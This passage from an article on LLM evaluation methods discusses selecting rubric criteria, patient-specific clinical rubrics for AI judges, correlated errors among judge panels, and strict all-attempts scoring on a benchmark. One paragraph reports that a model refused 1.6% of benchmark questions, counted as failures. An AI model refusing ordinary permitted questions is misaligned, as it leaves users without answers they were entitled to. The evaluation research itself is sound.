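Keeping the criteria that divide responses and dropping those that every response meets favours irrelevant criteria, as the formula for identical scores shows. Suppose half of all responses use bullet points, which have nothing to do with quality. A criterion about bullet points will divide a group of eight responses 99% of the time. If 99% of responses avoid inventing data, a criterion that forbids invented data will divide only 8% of groups.

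A builder who keeps only the criteria that separate models would keep the one for bullet points and drop the one against inventing data. Scores would vary more, but models would gain or lose marks for formatting, and a model that invented data would lose no marks for it. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore treat identical verdicts on a criterion as a reason to review it, since every attempt may have correctly met an essential requirement.

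A criterion that divides responses needs a separate check, such as agreement with expert judgements on tasks the builder did not use to write it. ARBOR relies on agreement with the existing grader, which is weaker evidence.

### Rubrics for individual patients

A detailed rubric can also give a judge information it lacks. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four models write treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same four models then scored every recommendation on seven questions, such as whether the doses were suitable. Under one protocol, the judges gave a score from 0 to 100 without a rubric. Under the other, they gave 0, 1 or 2 for each element of a rubric written for that patient, and software converted the total to a percentage.

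Without the rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 on every question. With it, averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the middle half of the scores covered a range 1.68 to 3.67 times as wide.

Baek and colleagues tested whether the judges could detect a known difference by having each model write some recommendations with reference documents, which were meant to improve quality, and others without. The score gap between the two kinds was 10–17 points without the rubric and 20–72 points with it. On one question the rubric widened the gap by a factor of 5.10, more than it widened the overall spread of scores on any question, so it did more than spread all the scores out.

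Some of this gain may come from overlap between the documents and the rubric. A recommendation that repeats the right guideline will meet more criteria, whether or not a doctor would consider it much better. Baek and colleagues had no clinicians' scores to test this. They also changed the rubric and the scoring method together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

The rubric reversed one comparison between models. Gemma-4's recommendations scored higher than Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions without it and lower on all seven with it. The rubric also made one judge, Nemotron, less consistent, raising the standard deviation of its repeated scores from 5.69 to 12.64. That much added noise can make a judge worse at separating responses if the real gap between their scores grows by a smaller factor.

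The evaluation required a separate rubric for each patient, checked by three senior diabetes specialists. Telling the judges to be strict took much less work, but without a rubric it lowered their average scores by only 1.3 to 3.5 points compared with telling them to be lenient.

### Panels of judges that share mistakes

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Using three judges costs three times as much as using one. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

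Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula that Xin applied to graders' errors then gives the number of independent votes:

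9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By the same formula, three judges provide 1.68 independent votes and five provide 1.95. If additional judges are as correlated as these, no panel can provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a tester needs correct labels to know which judge is best. The panel did beat the average judge, which was right about 67.5% of the time on the main dataset, so a panel can protect against choosing a poor judge.

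The number of votes for a label also gives a finer scale than a single verdict, and it carried some information about accuracy. The panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and on 63.1% of the others. But it was still wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. If nine judges all rate two answers as equal, they may have missed the same flaw.

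Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The average error correlation was 0.389 between model families and about 0.44 within them. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the overall correlation to 0.456. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

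These tests used classification and preference tasks, so judges of long reports or code may share more or fewer mistakes. Some of the counted errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Using all nine judges requires nine gradings per item, although the first five provide about 90% of the panel's independent information.

### Requiring success every time

A tester can also separate models better with the same items by checking whether a model succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes in wording or layout. One question, for example, asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

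Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The strict score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each of the four questions in a family, are all correct. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four from n. This chance is 1 if all six are right, 1/3 if five are right, 1/15 if four are right and 0 otherwise. The family's strict score is the product of these chances for its questions.

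The strict score can separate models that have the same ordinary score, because it depends on how their errors are spread across families. Suppose two models each give 24 wrong answers out of 3,264. One gives all of them in a single family, and the other gives one in each of 24 families. Both have an ordinary score of 99.3%, but the first has a strict score of 99.3% and the second has a strict score of 88.2%.

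The five best models had ordinary scores between 96% and 98%, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. The table shows how much clearer some of the gaps between models became under strict scoring. The z values come from the published confidence intervals and treat the models as independent.

| Models compared | Ordinary gap (points) | z | Strict gap (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 29.4 | 6.6 |
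| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.2 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Strict scoring made the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon more than five times as wide, but raised its z-score by only about 60%. It therefore separated the models somewhat better, though by far less than the wider gaps suggest, and it still could not distinguish the closest pairs. A paired comparison of results on each family would be more precise.

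Strict scoring also magnifies grading errors, because one false rejection can ruin a family's score. A second model reviewed the failures and flagged about 0.3% of all responses as possibly correct. If a grader wrongly rejected that share at random, a perfect model would have a strict score of about 95%. The loss would be smaller if the mistakes clustered on a few questions.

The meaning of a score also depends on why models fail. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time. Its strict score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so a large gap between models on this test may be weak evidence of a gap in reliability on text. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had failed during development,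 so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

The test requires six times as many responses as a single run. Four people also answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues audited the families that people found easy. They started with 315 complete families and kept 136.

### Stricter scoring or harder items

Harder items can separate leading models on abilities that easy items no longer test. Strict scoring mainly measures whether a model is consistent at tasks it can already do. Which method is better depends on how the model will be used. A mathematician who can check several proofs may need only one to be correct, while a company that automates thousands of routine tasks needs failures to be rare.

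Harder items take expert time to write, and graders tend to make more mistakes on them. Scores on new items also can't be compared directly with earlier results. If a model scores 95% on an old test and 70% on a new one, you can't tell from those scores whether it has improved unless other models have taken both tests. Older models may no longer be available to take the new test, because developers retire them. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash before the main evaluation for *Humanity's First Exam*, so the model is missing from the results. A builder can keep scores partly comparable by including a set of old items in the new test.

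Strict scoring breaks this link only if the tester drops the ordinary score, since both scores come from the same responses. However, older models with only one saved response per item must be rerun to get a strict score. Strict scoring also can't distinguish two models that always succeed on every item. Only harder items or a more demanding rubric can reveal a difference between them.
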